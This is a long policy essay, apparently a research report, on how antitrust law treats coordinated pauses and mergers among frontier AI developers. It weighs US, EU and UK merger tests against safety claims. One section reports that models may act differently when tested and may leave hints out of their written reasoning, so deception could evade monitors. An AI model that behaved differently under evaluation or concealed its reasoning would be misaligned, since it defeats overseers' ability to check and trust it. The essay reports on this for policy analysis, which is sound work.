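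The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It therefore cannot protect the companies from an antitrust suit, although a court would probably find that a promise to hire auditors does little harm to competition.

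In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By Law360's account, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for certain conversations.

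Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November and focused on legislation. It proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and govern the pace of frontier AI. By then Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and had voluntarily taken some other steps toward these principles. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", which seems at odds with the company's earlier offer to pause if others did. A speed limit set by Congress would largely remove the antitrust problem, but in September the Senate majority leader had doubted that any AI bill could pass soon.

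### Whether the law needs to change

Felstead wants clearer protection but not a general exemption. Congress could amend the 1984 Act to cover limits on output that reduce a demonstrated risk, as long as the limits expire and officials can review them. The Justice Department and the FTC could also explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, voted against the withdrawal when he was a commissioner, so he may be more open to new guidance than the September remarks suggest.

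Others think developers can do most of what they need under existing law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, and several recommended business review letters. One suggested a standards organisation. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that officials lack the expertise and would soon be asked to weigh other social goals too.

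The lawsuit complicates the argument for relying on guidance. Subscribers sued within a week of the essay, and no letter from the Justice Department could have stopped them. Their suit shows that the threat of private litigation is real, though not that the companies broke the law. Guidance might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, which would make such suits easier to defend against, but only Congress could rule them out.

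Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but accepts that developers should hold safety talks and proposes a way to structure them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name" because the largest companies would write the rules for everyone else. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race.

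These criticisms apply to some kinds of coordination more than others. Costly common standards can protect large companies from small ones, whereas a pause limited to the most capable models would give companies like Cohere time to catch up. Among the companies that pause, however, the leader keeps its lead. Suppose Anthropic were four months ahead of OpenAI and both paused for six months. Anthropic would still be four months ahead when they resumed, and would have earned six more months of revenue from the better model. A leader can want a pause for safety reasons and still profit from it, so the terms of the agreement matter more than anyone's motives.

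### Agreement or merger

Section 1 applies to agreements between separate companies, so two developers that agreed to stop training for six months could face triple damages. If they merged, the combined company could cancel one of its research programmes for good without making an agreement that Section 1 covers, because a 1984 Supreme Court decision treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one company.

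If competitors cannot lawfully agree to slow down, they can argue that only a merger will let them do it, and an authority cannot answer that they should have signed an agreement instead. Stricter limits on temporary coordination therefore strengthen the case for a permanent merger, even though a merger can do customers more harm. Suppose a six-month pause would cost customers $500 million once, after which the two companies would compete again, while a merger would end their competition permanently and cost customers $1 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the merger's cost has a present value of $20 billion, or 40 times the cost of the pause.

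The dilemma covers only some safety claims, because developers can already test each other's models, report incidents and fund joint research without merging. A merger might also fail to avoid the legal problem, because an authority or a court could block it for the same reasons that make an agreement to slow down illegal. And it would coordinate only the companies that merge. If five developers were racing, a merger of two would leave four that still could not lawfully agree to slow down. Bringing all five under one decision would take four mergers, whereas a single agreement could cover all five and keep them as competitors.

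A merger could also take too long. Amodei's warning concerned the following 6 to 12 months, but a major US merger investigation takes about a year. The companies must keep competing until a merger closes, so they could not begin the joint slowdown during the investigation.

A merger has one advantage over an agreement, which is that a single management can stop both training programmes, while two separate companies may each suspect the other of secretly training a new model. Embedded evaluators would reduce this advantage by letting each company check that the other had stopped. An agreement among all the leading developers could also hurt customers more than a merger of two would, because no competitor would be left to offer something better. If no official reviewed the terms, the developers might quietly include an understanding about prices.

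It would be better to let developers lawfully agree to a temporary pause than to approve a merger because the law forbids other ways of coordinating on safety. Felstead's amendment would do this if Congress kept it narrow. An official would have to accept the danger cited as grounds for a pause, the pause would end on a fixed date unless the official renewed it, and the agreement could not cover prices. Small developers could object before the agreement took effect. Merging companies could then no longer argue that a merger was their only lawful way to slow down.

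## How a merger authority could weigh a safety claim

Until legislators give developers a lawful way to slow down together, some will argue that only a merger can make them safer. An authority would have to assess that argument under existing law. US courts would give it little weight. The EU and the UK accept more kinds of benefit, but the companies must prove them, and a lower risk of catastrophe is among the hardest to prove.

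### What US courts accept

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger of Philadelphia's second and third largest banks. The banks argued that together they could compete with New York banks for the largest loans and help develop the local economy. The Court held that gains in one market cannot excuse harm to competition in another, and that a merger that lessens competition is not saved by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". Congress softened the rule for banks three years later, but AI developers have no such exception. Most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would fall outside any market they sell in.

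The 1978 engineers' case is a further obstacle. The Court wrote that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The case concerned an agreement between competitors, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to two merging developers who said that competing with each other made them careless. They would do better to argue that the merger would improve their product, for example by putting one company's stronger safeguards on the other's models. Lawyers call such a benefit an efficiency.

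Courts have been skeptical of even ordinary efficiency claims. In 2001 a federal appeals court stopped Heinz from buying Beech-Nut, a rival baby food maker. Heinz said it needed Beech-Nut's better recipes. The court asked why Heinz could not develop better recipes itself, perhaps for less than Beech-Nut would cost. A developer that wanted to buy a rival for its safety research would face the same question.

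An Idaho hospital case is even closer. St. Luke's, a hospital system, bought a large group of doctors in Nampa. The trial judge believed the deal would improve patients' care but still ordered St. Luke's to undo it, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. It held that better service to patients was not enough, because the companies had to show that the merger would not harm competition. A forecast about future AI models is unlikely to save a merger if even improvements in medical care that the judge accepted could not.

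No US federal appeals court appears to have allowed an otherwise illegal merger because of its efficiencies alone, and several have doubted that an efficiencies defence exists. The 2023 US merger guidelines allow companies to raise efficiencies but require them to show that the benefits would prevent a loss of competition in the affected market. They also exclude benefits that result from a loss of competition, which would rule out much of the safety benefit claimed for releasing models more slowly.

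In the US, a safety claim would therefore matter most before a case reached court. The agencies can decide not to sue, as the FTC did when it accepted the Pentagon's view of United Launch Alliance. This discretion lets officials take a real danger seriously, but then nobody might test the companies' evidence in public.

### The European and British tests

The new EU merger guidelines ended a 20-month review but did not change the legal test, according to Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026). They give companies more detail on how the Commission will treat efficiencies, including slower benefits from innovation and investment. According to Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, the Commission had never formally cleared a deal solely because of efficiencies and had mostly found the supporting analysis too weak. Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines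 formalising a decade of enforcement practice* notes that efficiencies had served as a supporting factor in cases such as UPS's bid for TNT Express, though the Commission prohibited that merger.

The April draft, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), sets three conditions, and a benefit must meet all of them:

- It must be verifiable, so that officials can judge whether it is likely, timely and large enough to make up for the harm.
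- It must be merger-specific, meaning that neither company could achieve a similar result alone or through a less restrictive arrangement.
- It must benefit consumers, a term that includes business customers, and in particular those the merger would otherwise harm.

The companies carry the burden of proof and must present a "theory of benefit" explaining how the merger would produce the improvement and why it would last. The Commission says it will hold their evidence to the same standard as its own evidence of harm. The business group ERT (2026) had questioned whether the previous guidelines asked for more proof than EU law requires. *Scale on up*, a commentary by the law firm Weil, finds the Commission more open to benefits than before but notes that companies must prove more when the harm is serious and certain. A merger of two leading AI developers would be such a case. Teresa Ribera,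 the EU's competition chief, said in April that the Commission would not approve deals based on companies' "wishful thinking", according to The Capitol Forum's *Ribera* (2026).

The draft also covers benefits outside the affected market, and "collective benefits" to society. Both count only if the customers whom the merger harms are substantially the same people who benefit, and their share of the benefit fully compensates them. Business Quarter and EUbusiness do not mention this overlap rule in their accounts of the final text. It probably survived, because the Commission took it from court judgments and earlier guidance on agreements between competitors. The wording on resilience, the economy's ability to withstand shocks, is more likely to have changed. In September Ribera promised to spell out how environmental resilience could help a deal win approval, according to Law360's *'Resilience,'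 Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

UK law has no overlap rule, so the CMA can consider "relevant customer benefits" even if they go to different customers from the ones who lose. These benefits are lower prices, higher quality, greater choice or more innovation in any UK market. They must be likely to arrive within a reasonable period and unlikely to arrive without the merger or a similar loss of competition. If a merger raised prices for software companies but gave hospitals a more reliable medical model, the CMA could weigh one against the other. The hospitals would have to be customers of the merging companies, directly or further along the supply chain. The benefit to a clinic that bought nothing from either developer but suffered fewer attacks would not count.

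The best UK precedent is another hospital merger. In 2017 the CMA found that combining two Manchester hospital trusts would reduce competition, but allowed the merger because the benefits to patients outweighed that loss. The health regulator had assessed the trusts' specific plans for particular medical services. Such decisions are rare. Analysis Group's *Economics of Efficiencies in Merger Clearance* (2026) concludes that efficiencies have had limited influence on clearances in the UK and the EU.

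### Whether a benefit to everyone is a benefit to customers

At first sight, lower catastrophic risk easily passes the EU's overlap rule. The draft accepts collective benefits if the harmed customers "form part of the group of beneficiaries", and lowering this risk benefits everyone, including those customers. The compensation requirement is harder to meet. According to a footnote in the draft, customers are less likely to receive full compensation when benefits are widely dispersed, and this benefit is among the most widely dispersed.

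Whether the safety benefit offsets customers' losses depends on how much the catastrophe would harm them. If the invented merger's cost of $9 billion a year fell evenly on 100 million customers, each would lose $90 a year. A catastrophe that cost the world $10 trillion, spread evenly over 8 billion people, would cost each person $1,250. To give each customer $90 of expected benefit, the merger would have to lower the yearly probability of that catastrophe by 7.2 percentage points. Hardly anyone thinks the yearly probability is as high as 7.2% to begin with.

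The answer is very different if the catastrophe would kill the customers. When governments assess safety rules, they often value small reductions in the risk of death at around $10 million per life. At that rate, a reduction of 9 in a million, or 0.0009 percentage points, is worth $90 a year to each customer. A merger that slightly lowered the risk of human extinction could therefore compensate its customers in full, even without counting the benefit to anyone else.

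Two legal objections remain. The first is that collective benefits, under the draft, come from correcting harm that customers' own consumption does to others. That description fits a customer who uses a model to attack clinics, but it fits much less well if a developer loses control of a model during training, before anyone has bought access to it. The companies could reply that customers' spending pays for the training, but this stretches the wording.

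The other objection is that the benefit must improve something on which companies compete. Linklaters' *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* stresses that resilience and sustainability count only as far as they matter to the competitive process and are not separate policy goals. According to Business Quarter, the final guidelines keep this limit. Developers compete on whether their models leak data or make mistakes, but there is little sign that they win many customers by lowering the risk of human extinction. However, the draft guidelines expressly recognise that customers may undervalue some benefits, such as lower pollution or more secure supplies, and catastrophic risk is an extreme case of the same problem.

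The Commission could therefore find enough overlap if it wanted to, at least for a catastrophe that would kill its victims. The companies would then have to show that the merger would cause the reduction in risk. Nobody can measure a change of 9 in a million in a risk that experts can't estimate to the nearest percentage point, so a claim that met the overlap rule would probably still fail for lack of proof.

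### One claim, three conditions

Suppose two leading developers tell an authority, "Together we will spend more on safety and release more slowly." These two promises need different evidence. More spending could improve the merged company's product without any loss of competition. By the companies' own account, they could release more slowly because they would no longer be competing.

| Condition | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would not |
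|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Safety budgets from before the merger talks, minutes of past release decisions, full results from outside testers | Pledges made after signing, studies commissioned for the case, selected test scores |
| Merger-specific | Failed attempts to cooperate or license, documents that link a rushed release to the other company | Proof that the merger is the most profitable option, spending that the law already requires |
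| Good for customers | Contracts in which customers paid more for safety, accident records, customers' own test results | An estimate of the world's benefit that leaves out the customers' share |

When merging companies promise to spend more on safety, officials should first ask what the promised amount is being compared with. If one company spends $600 million a year on safety and the other spends $500 million, a merged company that spent $700 million would spend more than either does now but $400 million less than the two combined. Even $1.2 billion, which is more than today's combined total, would be a cut if both budgets were due to grow by 40 percent next year, because the companies would have spent $1.54 billion without the merger. They might answer that they would no longer build the same tests twice, but they would then have to show which tests.

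Budgets from before the merger talks are the best evidence of what the companies would do on safety without the merger. The Commission's draft gives most weight to documents that managers produced in the ordinary course of business, and to outside studies finished before negotiations began. Officials would also need to check what each company counts as safety. Filtering rude chatbot replies and protecting a model from theft are both worth paying for, but they reduce different risks. Officials may learn more from how much computing capacity and senior researchers' time each company gives to safety than from how many dollars it spends, because both are scarce and neither company can add them quickly.

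If the companies claim they will release models more slowly after merging, the most useful records are minutes of past launch decisions. These would show whether safety staff had ever delayed a model, how long the delay lasted, what the company gave up, and whether executives overruled anyone. A company that has never delayed a launch when its testers asked can't expect officials to believe it will start doing so after a merger. Its managers may have changed their minds, but then they should be able to show a change they have already made.

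**Whether a merger is necessary.** Many of the promised benefits, such as joint testing, do not require a merger. The draft lets companies ignore purely hypothetical alternatives, but they must address every reasonably practical one, including licences and joint ventures. They cannot dismiss an alternative just because a merger would be more profitable. They have a better argument for merging when cooperation would mean giving confidential know-how to a competitor. For example, a developer might reasonably refuse to let a rival inspect the weights of its unreleased models.

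The draft also excludes anything a company must do anyway to comply with regulation. The EU's AI Act requires the largest developers to assess and reduce serious risks, so only effort beyond those duties would count. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the same reasoning would reduce the safety benefits that companies could claim in the United States.

A promise to release models more slowly is the harder one to weigh, because the evidence for it also supports the case against the merger. Suppose officials find an email showing that one company's executives cut testing by six weeks because the other company was about to launch. The email suggests that the merger would remove a source of haste. It also shows that the two companies push each other to improve their products quickly, which is what a competition authority is trying to protect. If the companies had rushed because of a third developer,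 the email would be weaker evidence that the merger harms competition, but the merger would not remove the pressure to rush.

**Whether customers benefit.** A merged company that finds more faults before launch gives its customers a better product. The draft treats this as a gain in quality and allows companies to estimate it from what customers would pay. But officials must subtract any price increase that results from the merger. If extra testing saves the average business customer $10,000 a year in accident costs and the merged company raises its price by $8,000 because customers have fewer alternatives, the net benefit is $2,000.

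The delay also costs customers money. Suppose a new model is worth $300 million a month more to customers than the old one, and the merged company holds it back for three extra months. Customers lose $900 million. If another developer launches an equally good model after one month, most customers can switch, and the loss is closer to $300 million. But any danger that comes from having such a model in use at all would then be postponed by only one month instead of three. The companies therefore can't argue both that rivals will limit customers' losses and that the delay will protect the world from such models. Their argument is stronger for faults specific to their own model, because extra testing could remove those whatever rivals do.

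Under US law, and probably under EU law, slower release would usually count as a harm. The draft treats closing research projects as a loss of innovation unless the companies can show that it leads to more innovation elsewhere. An authority should count a delay as a benefit only if the company has specified what it would test in the extra time and which results would stop the launch. Without those details, the authority would find it hard to distinguish a promise to release slowly from a plan to compete less.

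A narrower claim would be much stronger. Suppose outside testers had found that one company's models resisted misuse far better than the other's, and the merging companies had a detailed plan to put the stronger safeguards on both within six months. Officials could check the starting point, the method and the deadline, though they would still have to ask why the safer company could not license its safeguards instead of merging.

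### What safety tests can prove

Outside testers can compare two companies' existing models by measuring how often safeguards fail and how long an expert needs to get around them, and by checking whether a model can complete a simulated cyberattack. These tests are much less useful for predicting how a merged company would handle future models.

Even a perfect score on a safety test is weak evidence about rare events. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 percent. The upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about 3 million failed attempts, and the attempts would have to resemble what real attackers would do. Nobody knows what the attempts should look like for catastrophes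 that people have never seen.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it seemed to be in one. Testers can look for such signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

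These findings weaken a safety claim in two ways. First, a model might have concealed something, so a good test result gives an authority less reason to believe that the merging companies' models are safe. Second, a promise that depends on monitoring is less reassuring. If the companies promised to release a model only after checking its reasoning for signs of deception, they could keep that promise and still miss the deception.

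Opponents who say the merger would make AI more dangerous face the same uncertainty, because they can't use weak tests to prove that a merged company would be reckless. But the companies must prove the benefits they claim, so weak tests hurt them more. That is reasonable for an ordinary merger, because nobody has to merge. It would be less reasonable if the leading developers really were rushing towards a disaster and the tests were too poor to show it.

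Outside evaluators should still have a role if they examine how a company is run as well as its models. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could report whether safety staff get the computing capacity they ask for, how often managers grant exceptions, and what happened after earlier warnings. Those facts are easier to establish than the probability that a future model will escape control, and they are direct evidence of whether the company keeps its word.

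### Private information and the cost of mistakes

The companies know far more about their own models than the authority does, and they gain billions of dollars if the deal goes through. They can choose which tests to submit and when to stop testing. Officials can reduce this advantage by demanding every result from a given period, including abandoned tests, and by questioning safety researchers without executives present. Officials should be similarly cautious about rivals' warnings, because a rival may be more worried about facing a stronger competitor than about an accident.

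Authorities have accepted misleading technical information before. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would link them. The Commission found that matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1 percent of the price of WhatsApp, and left the approval in place.

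Officials should give little weight to a safety promise that is easy to make. Suppose, using invented percentages, that one in ten pairs of merging developers would be safer together. All of those pairs say so, but so do 80 percent of the others. The claim is then true for only 12 percent of the pairs that make it. Now suppose officials look for records of costly launch delays from before the deal, which 60 percent of the pairs that would be safer together have and only 5 percent of the others. Among pairs with such records, 57 percent would be safer together. Evidence helps whenever a company making a false claim would struggle to produce it.

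An authority could mistakenly accept a false safety claim or reject a true one. The first mistake permanently deprives customers of a competitor, and may even raise the risk of catastrophe if the merged company uses its larger computing capacity to develop AI faster. The second leaves in place a danger that the merger would have reduced, and could be far worse in a single case. Supporters of a safety exception can fairly say that competition law was not designed for losses that large.

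An authority that simply multiplied probabilities by losses would be easy to manipulate, because companies could strengthen their case by describing a worse catastrophe without adding any evidence. Suppose a merger costs customers $1 billion a year and would bring $4 billion a year in safety benefits if the companies' claim were true. The authority would approve it if the claim had more than a 25 percent chance of being true. If the companies describe a catastrophe 25 times as bad, the benefit becomes $100 billion and any chance above 1 percent is enough. An authority should therefore require a minimum standard of proof for the merger's effect on risk before it considers how bad the catastrophe would be.

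The general record of mergers is another reason for caution. Barbini and Renié, writing for the European consumer organisation BEUC, conclude that mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher markups (*Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, 2026). In the past ten years the European Commission cleared 95 percent of the cases it reviewed without conditions, according to The Brussels Times. Most of those deals were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that the Commission is too lenient, but it also doesn't suggest that the Commission often blocks good mergers. If an authority rejects a safety claim that is true, the companies can return with better evidence or find another way to cooperate. If a danger were too close to leave time for either, a government would need powers to act against every developer, including those with no plans to merge.

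### Turning promises into remedies

An authority can ask the merging companies to accept their safety claim as a binding condition. In December 2024 the CMA allowed the mobile operators Vodafone and Three to merge, which reduced the number of UK mobile networks from four to three. *A new approach to competition policy* notes that the clearance relied on behavioural commitments and came amid pressure to support mergers of strategic importance. The companies agreed to an eight-year network investment plan, with Ofcom checking their progress, and to cap certain prices for three years.

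That merger closed in 2025, so it is too early to say whether the remedy works. Engineers can count masts and measure signal strength, but a safety commitment has no obvious equivalent measures. An authority could require the merged company to devote a fixed share of its computing capacity to safety research, but the company might relabel other work as safety. It could require a minimum testing period, but the company might test carelessly. Requiring an independent evaluator to examine each model before release would be more useful, as long as the authority chose the evaluator and the company could not dismiss it.

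Conduct remedies, which are promises about how a company will behave, have a mixed record at best. When Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, merged with the concert company Live Nation in 2010, the companies promised not to punish venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the Justice Department said they had repeatedly broken the promise. It extended the settlement by five and a half years and added an independent monitor and a $1 million penalty for each violation. In 2024 it sued to break up the company. The merger shows how a company can keep breaking a promise for years while officials gather proof. The economist John Kwoka reviewed studies of past US mergers and found that prices rose more on average after mergers with conduct remedies than after those in which companies had to sell part of the business. His sample was small, though, and FTC economists disputed his methods.

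Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a merged developer saves $500 million a year by cutting its tests, and a monitor would detect the cuts one time in four, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover for breaking a merger condition, which would be enough for a large developer. The monitor would need staff who understand frontier models and do not hope to work for the company afterwards, and such people are scarce.

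The authority would also have to decide what happens to a promise to release slowly if a competitor moves ahead. The merged company would probably ask for an exception like the one in OpenAI's safety framework, which applies when rivals are less careful. But a promise that ended once a competitor was faster would add very little to what the company would do anyway. It would be better to make the company apply publicly to the authority, with evidence, to change the promise than to let it decide for itself.

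An authority would also have to decide how long a safety commitment should last. When Google bought Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission accepted commitments that last ten years, with a trustee to monitor them. In AI, a detailed testing rule written today could be useless in two years. But if the commitment expires sooner, customers may lose competition permanently in return for a temporary benefit. Suppose the merger costs customers $1 billion a year indefinitely, and the commitment is worth $1.5 billion a year to them but lasts five years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the cost has a present value of $20 billion and the benefit only $6.5 billion. An authority could reduce the problem by fixing the goals for the long term and letting the evaluator revise the tests each year. It could also keep the conditions in force until the company showed that new competitors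 had replaced the one it bought.

Breaking up a merged company is the penalty companies fear most, and one of the hardest for an authority to carry out. In 2007 the FTC ruled that a hospital merger in the Chicago suburbs had been illegal and had raised prices. But the hospitals had been together for seven years, and the agency feared that separating them would undo improvements in patient care, so it ordered them to set up separate teams to negotiate with insurers instead. Two AI developers would be even harder to separate once they had trained a model together, because both teams would know how it worked and neither would have enough computing capacity to train its successor.

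An authority could keep a break-up possible for the first year or two by requiring the merged company to maintain both research teams, both sets of computing contracts and a usable copy of each company's latest model. If the company broke its safety promises, the authority could order it to sell one team, with its contracts and model, to a new owner. But the two teams would have to stay largely independent for this to work, and the companies would gain much less from merging during that time. They would also have to keep running the second programme they had promised to slow down or close.
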